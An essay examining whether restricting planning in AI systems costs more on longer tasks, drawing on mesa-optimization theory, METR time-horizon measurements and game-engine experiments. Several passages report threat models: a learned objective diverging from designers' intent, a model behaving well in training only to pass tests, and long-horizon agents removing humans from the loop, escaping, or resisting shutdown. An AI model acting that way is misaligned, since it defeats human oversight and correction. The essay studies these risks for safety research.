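# Whether the cost of forgoing planning in AI grows with task horizon

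## What would it mean to forbid an AI to plan, and what is a task horizon?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting and comparing the results of each possible sequence. Route finders and chess programs have planned this way for decades, using procedures that programmers wrote and can inspect. Training a neural network adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network does well. Nobody writes the procedure the network ends up running, and it might include planning. Some safety researchers would rather it did not, and have looked for ways to build capable networks that never plan internally, or that plan only for the near future.

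The usual worry about such limits is that they make AI systems perform worse. A ban on planning may barely affect performance when the job is to answer a question or repair a line of code, but reduce it greatly when the job is to run a project for a month. If so, the ban gets harder to keep as companies give AI systems longer jobs. Whether this is right depends on what the ban forbids and what makes a job longer, and people use both "planning" and "longer" in several senses.

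### A maze solved by rule and by look-ahead

Suppose a program has to get from the entrance of a maze to the exit. It could follow the rule of always keeping a wall on its right, choosing each turn from the walls beside it without working out where any corridor leads. If all the walls connect, this rule gets it to the exit, though often by a long route. The rule is a reactive policy, which means it maps situations to actions without comparing alternatives at the moment of acting. A programmer can write such a policy, or training can produce it.

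Another program has a map. It lists possible routes, predicts where each one ends, and takes the shortest that reaches the exit. This is search, which means generating several candidates, evaluating them and choosing among them. It is also planning, because the candidates are sequences of actions and the program evaluates them by predicting their results. Search is the broader term, since a program that drafts ten headlines and keeps the best one is searching but not planning.

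Both programs may take the same path through an easy maze, so an observer cannot always tell them apart. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines an optimizer by its algorithm rather than its behaviour, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer, since its designer did the optimizing. Likewise, a program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following a few simple rules, without searching.

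Training is a search through possible networks, and it may find a network that itself searches for actions that score well on an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. The term refers to the whole network running this kind of algorithm, not to a small agent hidden inside it. Training can produce a mesa-optimizer without anyone intending it. For example, a general path-finding procedure takes less space than a list of every turn in a long maze, so a training process that favours compact solutions might settle on the procedure.

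The case for preventing internal search starts with the fact that programmers choose the training objective but not the objective that the network's own search pursues. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in training mazes where every door happens to be red. Its search may come to target either doors or red things. If it targets red things, then in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. A more capable system could take extreme actions in pursuit of such an objective, or could learn to behave well in training without sharing the designers' aim. One answer is to align the inner objective. Another, which Hubinger and colleagues also name, is to prevent mesa-optimizers, the networks that run such searches, from arising at all.

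The argument assumes that search gives a system coherent aims, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. A ban on search could therefore miss some dangerous systems and catch harmless ones. It would also be hard to enforce. They noted in 2019 that no precise general definition of an optimizer existed and that researchers had only limited ways to examine a network's internals.

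### Four different bans

"No planning" can name at least four restrictions, and evidence about one of them often says little about another.

**Restriction A** forbids internal search but allows written reasoning. Internal search is search that a network carries out in its hidden activations, rather than in written text or outside software. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a language model produces before its answer. Under Restriction A, a model may still write out three plans and compare them, and an overseer can read the comparison. Hubinger and colleagues suggest some ways to discourage internal search, none of them guaranteed to work: penalising the time a network spends computing, keeping its tasks narrow, or having ordinary software do the searching so that the network gains less from doing it internally.

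**Restriction B** forbids written reasoning but allows any computation in the model's activations, so the model must answer immediately. B has little appeal as a safety measure because it removes the text an overseer could read and leaves the hidden computation in place. Much of the available evidence concerns B because experimenters can impose it with an instruction, whereas nobody can simply switch off internal search. Removing the tree search from a chess program also resembles B more than A, because the network keeps any look-ahead it has learned.

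**Restriction C: neither.** With internal search and written reasoning both gone, what remains is close to the wall-follower in the maze.

**Restriction D: no optimisation for distant outcomes.** This restriction limits how far ahead a system's aims reach but leaves open how it chooses its actions. One example is myopic training, which rewards each step on its own merits and not for its distant consequences. Whether it works is an empirical question. The best-known legal proposal also falls under this restriction. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes barring developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and placing stringent controls on the resources needed to build them.

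They argue that if an advanced system's objective is to maximise its reward, and people may at some point withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if it can. They say the same of long-term planners in general. Tests are unlikely to reveal such an incentive. Cohen explained on the Center for AI Policy podcast in September 2024 that a system that recognises a test has every reason to pass it, and that a test offering a real chance of escape might end in an escape.

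Their proposed legal definition covers algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those that better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Cohen would use training computation as a rough proxy for capability, exempt systems that purely imitate people, and relax the rule once researchers know how to make such agents safe. He conceded that no one can yet define the dangerous class precisely.

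A system can meet either restriction A or restriction D while breaking the other. In Cohen's proposed Boxed Myopic AI, an agent works with a person in a sealed room, and the only reward that counts is what it receives before the door opens. The agent may plan freely within that episode, so it meets D and breaks A. Plants are an example of the reverse. As Hubinger and colleagues describe them, they carry out heuristics selected by evolution without searching, yet some of those heuristics bring benefits years later. A network could acquire similar habits from long-delayed rewards. It would meet A but break D, because its training would not have been myopic. A legal definition based on producing plans probably wouldn't cover such a network.

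### Three meanings of "horizon"

Cohen and colleagues use "time horizon" to mean how far ahead consequences count. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, designers often set this horizon with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward *n* steps away counts for γ to the power *n* of its full value. With γ at 0.9, a reward fifty steps away keeps about half a percent of its value, while with γ at 0.99 it keeps about 60 percent.

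A horizon can also be the number of dependent steps in a task, meaning steps that can't be done properly until earlier ones are finished. Osogami's *Position* (2025) is close to this sense, since it argues for regulating AI agents based on the sequences of actions they take autonomously.

The figures that dominate public discussion use a third measure, the time a skilled person would need for the task. The three measures often disagree. A chess move can take a person a minute and depend on consequences twenty moves away, while copying addresses can take a day and need no foresight. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its tasks are meant to be coherent units that nobody can trivially split up. The typical long task is debugging a complex system,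 where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have tried. Human time is therefore loosely tied to the number of dependent steps, although no one counts them.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR is a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Its method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person takes three seconds to pick out the shell script among four file names, nine minutes to fix the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to speed up a program for testing trading strategies.

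Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The suite has since grown to 228 tasks with typically about four human attempts each, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*; for 29 percent of the tasks the human times were missing or unusable and an expert's figure stands in. The AI model then gets the same instructions inside a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. METR now makes six independent runs per task and scores each a success or a failure. For each model it fits a curve:

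*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The values of *h* and *β* are fitted to the data. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts it succeeds half the time. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time is between a sixth and a quarter of *h*. If we take it to be a fifth and use natural logarithms, *β* is about 0.86, which means a model succeeds on roughly 36 percent of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 12 percent of tasks ten times as long.

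METR states that a two-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works on it. It reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The horizon doesn't measure planning either. Kwa and colleagues sorted 32 failed runs by o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and attributed six to poor planning or choice of tools and sixteen to giving up too soon. The sample is small and the model is old, but a longer horizon can clearly come from persistence as well as better planning.

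The horizon penalty *k*, the factor by which a restriction divides *h*, is a convenient measure of the restriction's effect, but an imperfect one. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold cut from 30 minutes to 3 would reflect a much smaller drop in ability than a tenfold cut from five hours to 30 minutes. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Comparing one model with and without a restriction on the same tasks avoids some of these problems, because an error that scales every human time equally cancels out of *k*.

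### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument that a ban on planning will not last has four premises:

1. The ban is cheap on short tasks.
2. Its relative cost rises with the length of the task.
3. The work people value and pay for is getting longer.
4. Developers or governments drop a restriction once its cost passes some level.

Premise 1 is the easiest to check. Researchers have removed search from game-playing systems and written reasoning from language models, and measured how much performance those systems lost on quick tasks. Most of that evidence concerns restriction B, though, and applies to restriction A only with further assumptions.

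Premise 2 is ambiguous. Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours and a restriction divides it by four, with *β* at 0.86 throughout. The model's success rate falls from about 97 to 89 percent on ten-minute tasks, and from 50 to 23 percent on eight-hour tasks, a loss of more than half. The relative loss rises steeply with task length even though *k* is constant. This result isn't specific to planning, since any handicap that shortened the horizon by the same factor would produce it. A stronger version of the premise holds that *k* itself grows, because long tasks need planning more. Nate Soares argues for something close to this in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, because he thinks hard long tasks require pursuing a target through a wide range of obstacles. Deciding between the versions requires both a theory of when longer tasks need more planning and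 measurements of *k* at different task lengths. Even the stronger version would matter much less if long tasks can be done without a system that plans far ahead, for instance by splitting them into short pieces.

Premise 3 has some support in METR's finding that models' time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. But this trend measures what models can do on a set of test tasks. It doesn't show how fast task lengths are growing now, or whether the tasks in paid work are getting longer too.

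Premise 4 concerns institutions rather than machines. Cohen granted that his boxed agent, cut off from rapid dealings with the economy, would be inconvenient for some uses, and his interviewer expected businesses to build systems without such constraints unless someone intervened. Hubinger and colleagues had the same pressure in mind when they suggested replacing one general system with many narrow services, which they said might be a way of "remaining competitive". A law of the kind Cohen and colleagues want would prevent individual firms from making this choice. That weakens the premise without refuting it, since legislatures also respond to economic costs. The premise also doesn't specify what "some level" is. A constant *k* might mean a delay of a few months or several years behind unrestricted models, depending on how fast horizons double, and whether a fixed penalty stays tolerable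 depends largely on the length of that delay.

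## Why would longer tasks need more planning, and when would they not?

The stronger version of premise 2 holds that the horizon penalty *k* grows with task length. Theorists have given several reasons that would support it, but most concern features that long tasks often have, such as novelty or irreversible choices, rather than length itself.

### When training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues consider how much work it takes to find a policy that performs well. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training can do the work in advance by building good heuristics into the network, or the network can do it by searching for a good action once it sees the situation.

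Training has to spread its effort over every situation the network might meet. Suppose there are *N* of them, each calling for a different policy, and training can supply *P* bits in total. Producing a network that can search costs *f*(*x*) bits, where *x* is the number of bits of search the network can then do in any one situation. The remaining effort goes into habits, so each situation gets

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

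bits, and Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the *x* that makes this total largest. To see how it behaves, take some invented numbers: let *P* be 10,000 and *f*(*x*) be *x*². With ten situations the best *x* is 5, and each situation gets 1,002.5 bits, against 1,000 from habits alone. With a hundred situations the best *x* is 50, which gives 125 bits against 100. With a thousand, all the effort goes into search, and each situation gets 100 bits against 10. A ban on search would cost a quarter of a percent in the first case, 20 percent in the second and 90 percent in the third.

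The horizon argument depends on this steep rise, but the rise comes from variety, and length does not appear in the formula. A month of processing near-identical invoices adds almost nothing to *N*, while a day spent on an unfamiliar fault may add a lot. Length matters more directly through two other conditions that Hubinger and colleagues list, because long paid jobs usually require memory and involve other people. A network with memory can store intermediate results, which makes a complex search easier to run. A network that has to predict people, who often search for good actions themselves, may use the same search machinery to choose its own actions.

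Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that the amount of training needed to produce a network that searches hardly depends on how varied the situations are. They published the same argument as an online post, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, where a reader objected that a useful search needs a good deal of knowledge about its subject, which training also has to supply.

Another objection in the comments is that search generalises to new situations only if the system can judge accurately what its options are, what each would lead to and how good the result would be. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, had the exact rules of each game, so it never mispredicted the effect of a move. The best-known programs for the video games Dota and StarCraft had no such rules to search with, and the commenter noted that most of their skill seemed to come from training, though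 the commenter conceded that those networks might have learned some hidden form of search. A reply in the thread held that the difference is a matter of degree, since habits do fairly well even in varied settings and search continues to improve on them.

The objection matters for long tasks because habits and predictions are both poor guides when a task keeps leading to situations that training didn't cover.

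### Soares on long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares attributes the need for planning to task length itself. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (November 2023), he describes a long task as steering the world into one particular outcome despite repeated obstacles that nobody can list in advance. To succeed, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way around it and return to the same target, because a system that switched to a new target each time would seldom reach any of them.

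Soares calls this turning back "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, which makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. In this sense, a chess program that beats its opponent whatever the opponent plays wants checkmate. He concludes that being able to do long tasks and tending to want things are more or less the same fact, though both come in degrees. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he adds that the target a system pursues need not be the one its designers trained it for, though he admits he gives even less argument for this. Such a system would treat its makers as another obstacle if they tried to shut it down.

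If Soares is right, a ban on pursuing distant outcomes (Restriction D) must also impair the ability to do long tasks. It is less clear whether a ban on internal search (Restriction A) would do the same. Soares finds it hard to imagine a successful long-term planner without strong optimisation somewhere inside it, but persistence alone doesn't require search. A thermostat returns to its target temperature after every disturbance. A scaffold that shows a model the same written goal before each step also produces some persistence, and people can read and change that goal. Soares could fairly answer that a thermostat deals with only one kind of obstacle, but then the need for search comes from the variety of obstacles, as it does in Hubinger and colleagues' model.

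A critical review under the post lists possibilities that Soares does not discuss. A system might pursue a long-term goal but care more about acting with integrity, or developers might keep a person in the loop and never build systems that do long tasks alone. The first would make persistence less dangerous but no less necessary. The second gives up some of the autonomy that makes long tasks attractive to businesses.

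Neither Soares nor Hubinger and colleagues state the full horizon argument. Soares does not discuss what a ban would cost. Hubinger and colleagues worry about staying competitive, but they tie the value of search to variety, not duration. The four-premise version combines these parts with METR's trend in time horizons and a guess about how institutions respond to costs. Someone could accept every part and still doubt that they combine into a sound argument.

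### Branching

A planner with *b* options at each of *d* steps has *b*^*d* possible sequences to consider, so doubling the number of steps squares the number of sequences. Five options over ten steps make about 9.8 million sequences, which a computer checking a million a second could check in about ten seconds. Over twenty steps there are about 95 trillion, which would take the same computer about three years.

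Trying every sequence of actions is infeasible on a long task, but that is a problem for planners, not proof that long tasks need planning. A wall-follower in a maze faces just as many routes and never counts them. Preparing for surprises is even harder for a planner, since a complete plan needs a separate branch for every way each step might turn out. The case for planning requires showing that on some tasks no compact set of habits picks the right action.

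*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) studies when such habits exist. It uses classical planning, in which a list of true-or-false facts describes the world, and each action requires some facts and changes others. Deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete in general, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Particular families of planning problems can still be easy.

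Blocks World, where a robot hand moves blocks between piles, is such a family. To clear the top of a block, the robot finds the block sitting on it, clears that one first, empties its hand and lifts that one off. The robot can follow this rule for any number of blocks without comparing alternatives. Mao and colleagues explain this with what they call width, roughly the number of finished subgoals that a planner must avoid undoing while working on the next one. Clearing a block has a width of 1, and delivering a single package in a simple transport problem has a width of 0. They prove that when the width stays constant however many objects there are, working backwards from the goal finds a plan in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

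In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse and can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Sokoban's width keeps growing with the size of the puzzle. Mao and colleagues think a small policy may not exist for problems like this, where free space or carrying capacity is limited and each move can use up something that a later move needs. Their theorems set only upper limits on the size of network a task requires, so they don't prove that Sokoban lacks a small policy, though nobody has found one that works in general.

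Habits can also succeed while taking more steps than necessary. Mao and colleagues trained one network with three layers and another whose number of layers grew with the number of blocks. With fifty blocks on the table, both cleared the target block every time, because moving blocks at random eventually clears it. The three-layer network took an average of 15.7 moves and the deeper one 3.5. A test that recorded only success or failure, as METR's does, would have shown no difference.

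The comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* describe a short task that seems to require search. One commenter had claimed that habits could reach any level of performance. Another replied with a game in which a player starts with a random string of characters and adds an A or a B each turn. After every turn, the game scrambles the string with SHA-256, a cryptographic function, and after ten turns the first bit decides whether the player wins. There are only 1,024 possible sequences of moves, so a program that can compute SHA-256 can try them all almost instantly. It is hard to see how a habit would help, because the effects of a move follow no usable pattern. The first commenter agreed and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define them.

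### Serial depth

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. A network with a hundred layers can therefore carry out roughly a hundred dependent steps before it has to produce its next word or action. If a decision takes two hundred steps, each relying on the one before, and no shortcut exists, no amount of training will let the network make that decision in one pass.

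Mao and colleagues found this limit in a delivery problem. They trained networks on maps with fewer than ten cities and tested them on larger maps. A three-layer network solved every problem with ten cities, 30 percent of those with thirty and 23 percent of those with fifty. A network whose number of layers grew with the map solved all the problems. The network has to trace a whole route to the destination to choose the first road, and longer routes take more layers to trace.

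Written reasoning lifts the limit because each word a language model writes becomes input to its next pass. A hundred-layer model that writes a thousand words before acting can chain together something like 100,000 layers of computation. A ban on written reasoning (Restriction B) should therefore hurt more as individual decisions get deeper, and researchers can test this in experiments with language models.

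Restriction A bans internal search but allows written reasoning, so problems that need more serial depth should rely less on what it bans. A search inside a single pass is limited to that pass's layers, so it can consider many options in parallel but can't follow any of them very far. The deeper the problem, the more of the search has to take place in text, which the restriction allows. Serial depth is often a good argument that long problems need more computation, but it is a poor argument that they need hidden search.

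A long task also doesn't necessarily require deep decisions. A week of debugging may consist of many shallow ones. An agent that takes five hundred actions gets at least five hundred passes through its network and can leave itself notes in files along the way. Some long plans are shallow as well. Mao and colleagues calculate that if a known rule breaks every goal into *b* subgoals, and each of those into *b* more, the depth a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the plan's length. With three subgoals at each level, a plan of a thousand steps is about six levels deep.

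Their constructions also show how hard it would be to draw the line that Restriction A needs, because each network, seen from the outside, maps a situation to an action. In one construction, the layers work backwards from the goal and keep track of every set of subgoals that would achieve it, which amounts to a search in the activations. In another, a learned rule picks the next subgoal directly, and the layers follow a single chain.

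### Errors that accumulate

Longer tasks also give a system more chances to go wrong. In the bleakest model any slip ruins the whole job, and success decays exponentially with length. Research on imitation learning gives a more careful account. There, a learner studies recordings of an expert at work and becomes a reactive policy that does what the expert would have done. (The expert may well have planned.)

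Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace the standard worry about longer tasks to work by Ross and Bagnell in 2010. After its first mistake, a learner that copies an expert is in a situation the expert never got into, so it has nothing to copy and may do badly from then on. If a task has *H* steps worth one point each, and the learner errs on a fraction *ε* of them, it makes about *εH* mistakes. Each mistake may lose up to *H* points, so the total loss can reach about *εH*². With one error per thousand steps, that is 10 points out of 100 on a hundred-step task and all 1,000 points on a thousand-step task. Ross and Bagnell showed that losses this large do occur on some tasks.

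If the expert watches the learner and shows it what to do in the situations it gets into, the loss falls to about *εμH*, where *μ* is the most loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When *μ* is 2, the thousand-step job loses about 2 points instead of 1,000. But when a single wrong action can ruin the whole job, *μ* is as large as *H*, and the loss again grows with the square of *H*. Whether mistakes accumulate badly therefore depends on whether they are recoverable, as well as on *H*.

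Foster and colleagues then found that even without correction, much of the problem comes from the training method. The older analysis has the learner minimise the number of steps on which it disagrees with the expert. Suppose it instead picks the policy that makes the expert's recordings most probable, which is how developers train language models to predict text. The guarantee becomes

loss ≤ 8*R* × ln(2|Π| / *δ*) / *n*

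where *R* is the total reward at stake, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, *n* is the number of complete recordings and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. *H* has disappeared. With a million candidate policies and a 5 percent chance of failure, 14,000 recordings keep the loss below 1 percent of *R*, whether each recording lasts ten steps or ten thousand. The proof puts a limit on the chance that the learner departs from the expert at *any* point in the job. If it never departs, it never reaches unfamiliar ground.

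In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the learner worse relative to the expert. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as the networks behind language models do, and the expert must always act the same way in the same situation. If the expert acts partly at random and every step carries a reward, the number of recordings the learner needs can grow with *H*² again. Longer recordings also contain more data, so the learner uses more data on longer tasks even when the number of recordings stays the same.

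The guarantee assumes that the set of candidate policies contains a perfect copy of the expert. This matters for planning because an expert who looks many moves ahead may make choices that no network of a given size can reproduce without planning, and then this form of the guarantee no longer applies. The accumulation of errors therefore gives little independent reason to think long tasks need planning. Whether they do still depends on whether a compact policy exists, and also on whether mistakes are recoverable. Planning doesn't obviously solve the problem of mistakes either, since a system that made a plan and never checked it again would be just as exposed to them.

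### How far ahead is it worth looking?

Planning relies on predictions, which can be wrong. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a system with an inaccurate model of the world can do better by looking less far ahead than the task seems to require. They used one discount factor to score the system's performance, set at 0.99 in their experiments, and a separate discount factor, *γ*, for the system's planning.

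With *γ* at 0, the only policy that can be best is to take the largest immediate reward every time. As *γ* approaches 1, almost any policy might be best under some model of how the world works. In a world with ten states and two actions, that means at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With so many candidates, a system that has estimated its model from little data is likely to choose a policy that looks good only because of the model's mistakes, which statisticians call overfitting. In Jiang and colleagues' bound, the part of the loss that comes from model error grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − *γ*)², so moving *γ* from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a hundred or more. In their random test worlds, the best *γ* was often below 0.99, and it rose as the system got more data.

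*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) presents a method that plans further ahead in situations where its model has proved reliable. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* considers accurate models and identifies features of the rewards and state transitions that limit the loss from planning only a short way ahead, so even a system with perfect predictions may gain little from planning far ahead.

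Predictions are often worst on long tasks in unfamiliar settings. For now, a system forbidden to optimise for distant outcomes should therefore lose less performance than it would if its predictions were better. That loss should grow as predictions improve, and a theorem suggests that systems competent at long tasks also predict well.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as *n* stages. They assumed that on every such goal an agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best achievable. They then proved that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can recover from them the probability *P* that a given action leads to a given state, with an error of at most

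√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The method is to offer the agent pairs of goals and infer the probability of an event from which goal it chooses. For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the error in the inferred probability is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle goals of 11 stages, and at most 0.07 if it can handle goals of 101 stages. An agent that is good only at goals it can reach with its next action need not contain any such model.

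The theorem assumes a finite world that the agent can observe completely. In tests on a simulated world with twenty states, the recovered model grew more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds the agent can observe only partly.

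Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows that the model exists, not that the agent plans with it. A network could satisfy a ban on internal search and still contain all the predictions a search would need. That makes the ban more fragile, because a little more training or some outside software might be enough to put those predictions to use.

Together with Jiang and colleagues' finding, this suggests a different version of premise 2 from the usual one. As systems acquire better models of the world, the best distance to look ahead increases, so a ban on looking far ahead could reduce performance by more even if tasks stayed the same length. This is an inference from two results about small formal worlds, and nobody knows how large the effect would be in practice.

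### Why length can mislead

If difficulty grows with the number of possible sequences, a fifty-step task should be vastly harder than a ten-step one. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, checked this against 155 games and puzzles that researchers use to test learning algorithms. They calculated every state of each one, more than 100 million in some cases.

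Their measure, the effective horizon, is based on a simple learner. The learner tries every sequence of *k* actions, plays on at random *m* times from the end of each, and then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average score. With *A* actions available at each step, the effective horizon is *k* + log_A(*m*), using the values of *k* and *m* that minimize this sum while still letting the learner find the best policy at least half the time. A game with three actions that needs one step of look-ahead and 81 random playouts per sequence has an effective horizon of 1 + 4 = 5, however long the game lasts.

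When exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward and every other sequence earns nothing, the effective horizon is about as long as the task. Random play almost never finds the reward, so it doesn't show which first action was right. When every correct action earns a point, the effective horizon is short and barely grows with the length of the task. It stays short even if the learner receives all the points at the end, because partial success still earns partial credit, and random playouts that begin with a good action therefore score slightly higher on average.

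Learning a task can take far less practice than the worst-case formula predicts. For the first fifty steps of the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, there are three actions per step, and the formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of practice. However, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, and two standard learning algorithms each mastered the game in under 1.5 million steps.

In 104 of the 155 games, a player could act optimally by choosing the action that would turn out best if all later play were random. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found the best policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 games, but in only 15 of the other 51. The effective horizon predicted how much practice PPO needed better than the worst-case formula did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.24.

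Laidlaw and colleagues measured how hard a task is to learn by trial and error. A policy that took a great deal of practice to learn may need no look-ahead once the network has learned it, so their results don't directly show how much a ban on planning would hurt performance. Their games also contain no chance events, and their measure doesn't account for a network's ability to apply what it learned in one situation to a similar one. Still, most of these games need very little look-ahead, even though some are two hundred steps long, which makes it hard to believe that length by itself creates a need for it.

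A long task can need little planning if mistakes are caught at once and are easy to undo. Suppose a programmer spends a month converting two thousand web pages to a new format. An automatic check runs after each page, and one command restores the earlier version. An AI system with no foresight might spoil one page in fifty, but it would see the failure immediately and redo the page, adding about 2 percent to the work.

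In the second job, a chemist has an afternoon to identify an irreplaceable sample that is large enough for only two of the five available tests. Some tests are informative only after others. If the chemist starts with the wrong one, working carefully afterward won't recover the material it used. A system without foresight that picked a bad first test one time in three would lose a third of the job's value on average, and it might not discover the mistake until the end.

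The first job takes a person perhaps forty times as long as the second, but a ban on planning would probably hurt performance on the first much less. METR would not count a job that splits up so easily as one long task, but its measure still covers long, connected jobs where feedback is quick and mistakes do little harm.

### What should make the cost rise

The features in the table below should make a ban more expensive, and some of them accompany length more closely than others.

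| Feature of the task | Why a ban would cost more | Link with length |
|---|---|---|
| Early choices that nobody can undo | Feedback arrives too late to help | Weak: a short job can begin with one |
| Steps that compete for scarce time, money or space | The best action now depends on what later steps will need | Fairly strong in large projects |
| No credit for partial success | Neither training nor feedback shows which steps were right | Moderate |
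| Many situations unlike those in training | Habits don't cover them | Fairly strong, but predictions get worse too |
| Single decisions with many dependent steps | One pass through the network has too few layers; this mainly affects bans on written reasoning | Weak |
| Reliable predictions about distant results | Looking further ahead pays off | None: depends on the system and the field |

If this is right, *k* should vary a good deal between tasks that take a person the same time. One could test this by holding human time fixed and changing one feature, for example by removing the agent's ability to restore earlier versions of its work. It would also mean that experiments on software tasks, which make up most of METR's suite, may understate how much the same ban would hurt performance in a laboratory, a negotiation or a construction project, because programmers can usually rerun tests and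 undo a bad change.

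## What happened when search was removed from game-playing systems?

Many game-playing programs built on neural networks have two separable parts, the network and a search program. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a value, which estimates who will win. The search program uses these outputs to look ahead. Researchers can turn off the search program and let the same network pick moves by itself, which is a cleaner comparison than anyone has managed for paid work.

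Papers on game-playing systems usually report strength in Elo, a rating system in which only the differences between players' ratings matter. A player rated 200 points above another should score about 75 percent against it, and a player 400 points above should score about 91 percent. Different tournaments use different scales, so only gaps within one tournament are reliable.

### The same network with and without search

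*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from only the rules. Before each move, the program ran a series of simulations. Each simulation followed promising moves from the current position until it reached a position the search hadn't examined, got the network's move probabilities and value for that position, and added the value to the running average of every move along the path. The search was more likely to try moves with high averages, high probabilities and few earlier visits. During training, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, and the program favoured the moves it had visited most. The network was then trained to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, so the next round of searching started with better predictions.

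After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero with search had an Elo rating of 5,185. The raw network, which played its most probable move without searching, had a rating of 3,055. If the Elo formula held over so large a gap, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. It was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan (3,144), an earlier version that used search and beat the European champion in October 2015. About two years of better training had almost made up for the lack of search, but by then the programs with search were far stronger too.

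*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested AlphaZero and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero on 10,000 chess puzzles, with and without 400 simulations per move. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. Search raised the share of puzzles AlphaZero solved from 56.1 to 95.6 percent, and Leela's share from 88.6 to 99.6 percent. A more recent network, described in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), gained almost 1,600 points from 100,000 searches per move, though the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137.

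| Network | Elo without search | Elo with search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3,055 | 5,185 (5 seconds per move) | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 1,777 | 2,470 (400 simulations) | 693 |
| Leela, chess | 2,292 | 2,858 (400 simulations) | 566 |
| *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | 1,658 | 3,251 (100,000 searches) | 1,593 |

Even for one network in one game, the performance lost by removing search therefore depends on how much search the unrestricted competitor can do.

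### Chess by intuition

To see how much of a search program's skill a network could learn, Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own networks. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, spending 50 milliseconds per move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing time. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scores every legal move and chooses the one with the highest score.

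They call this playing without explicit search. Under the definitions used here it is a search, since the system compares candidate moves, but it hardly counts as planning because it looks only one move ahead. The table's figures for AlphaZero and Leela without search come from a stricter test, in which the network evaluates the position once and plays the move it gives the highest probability.

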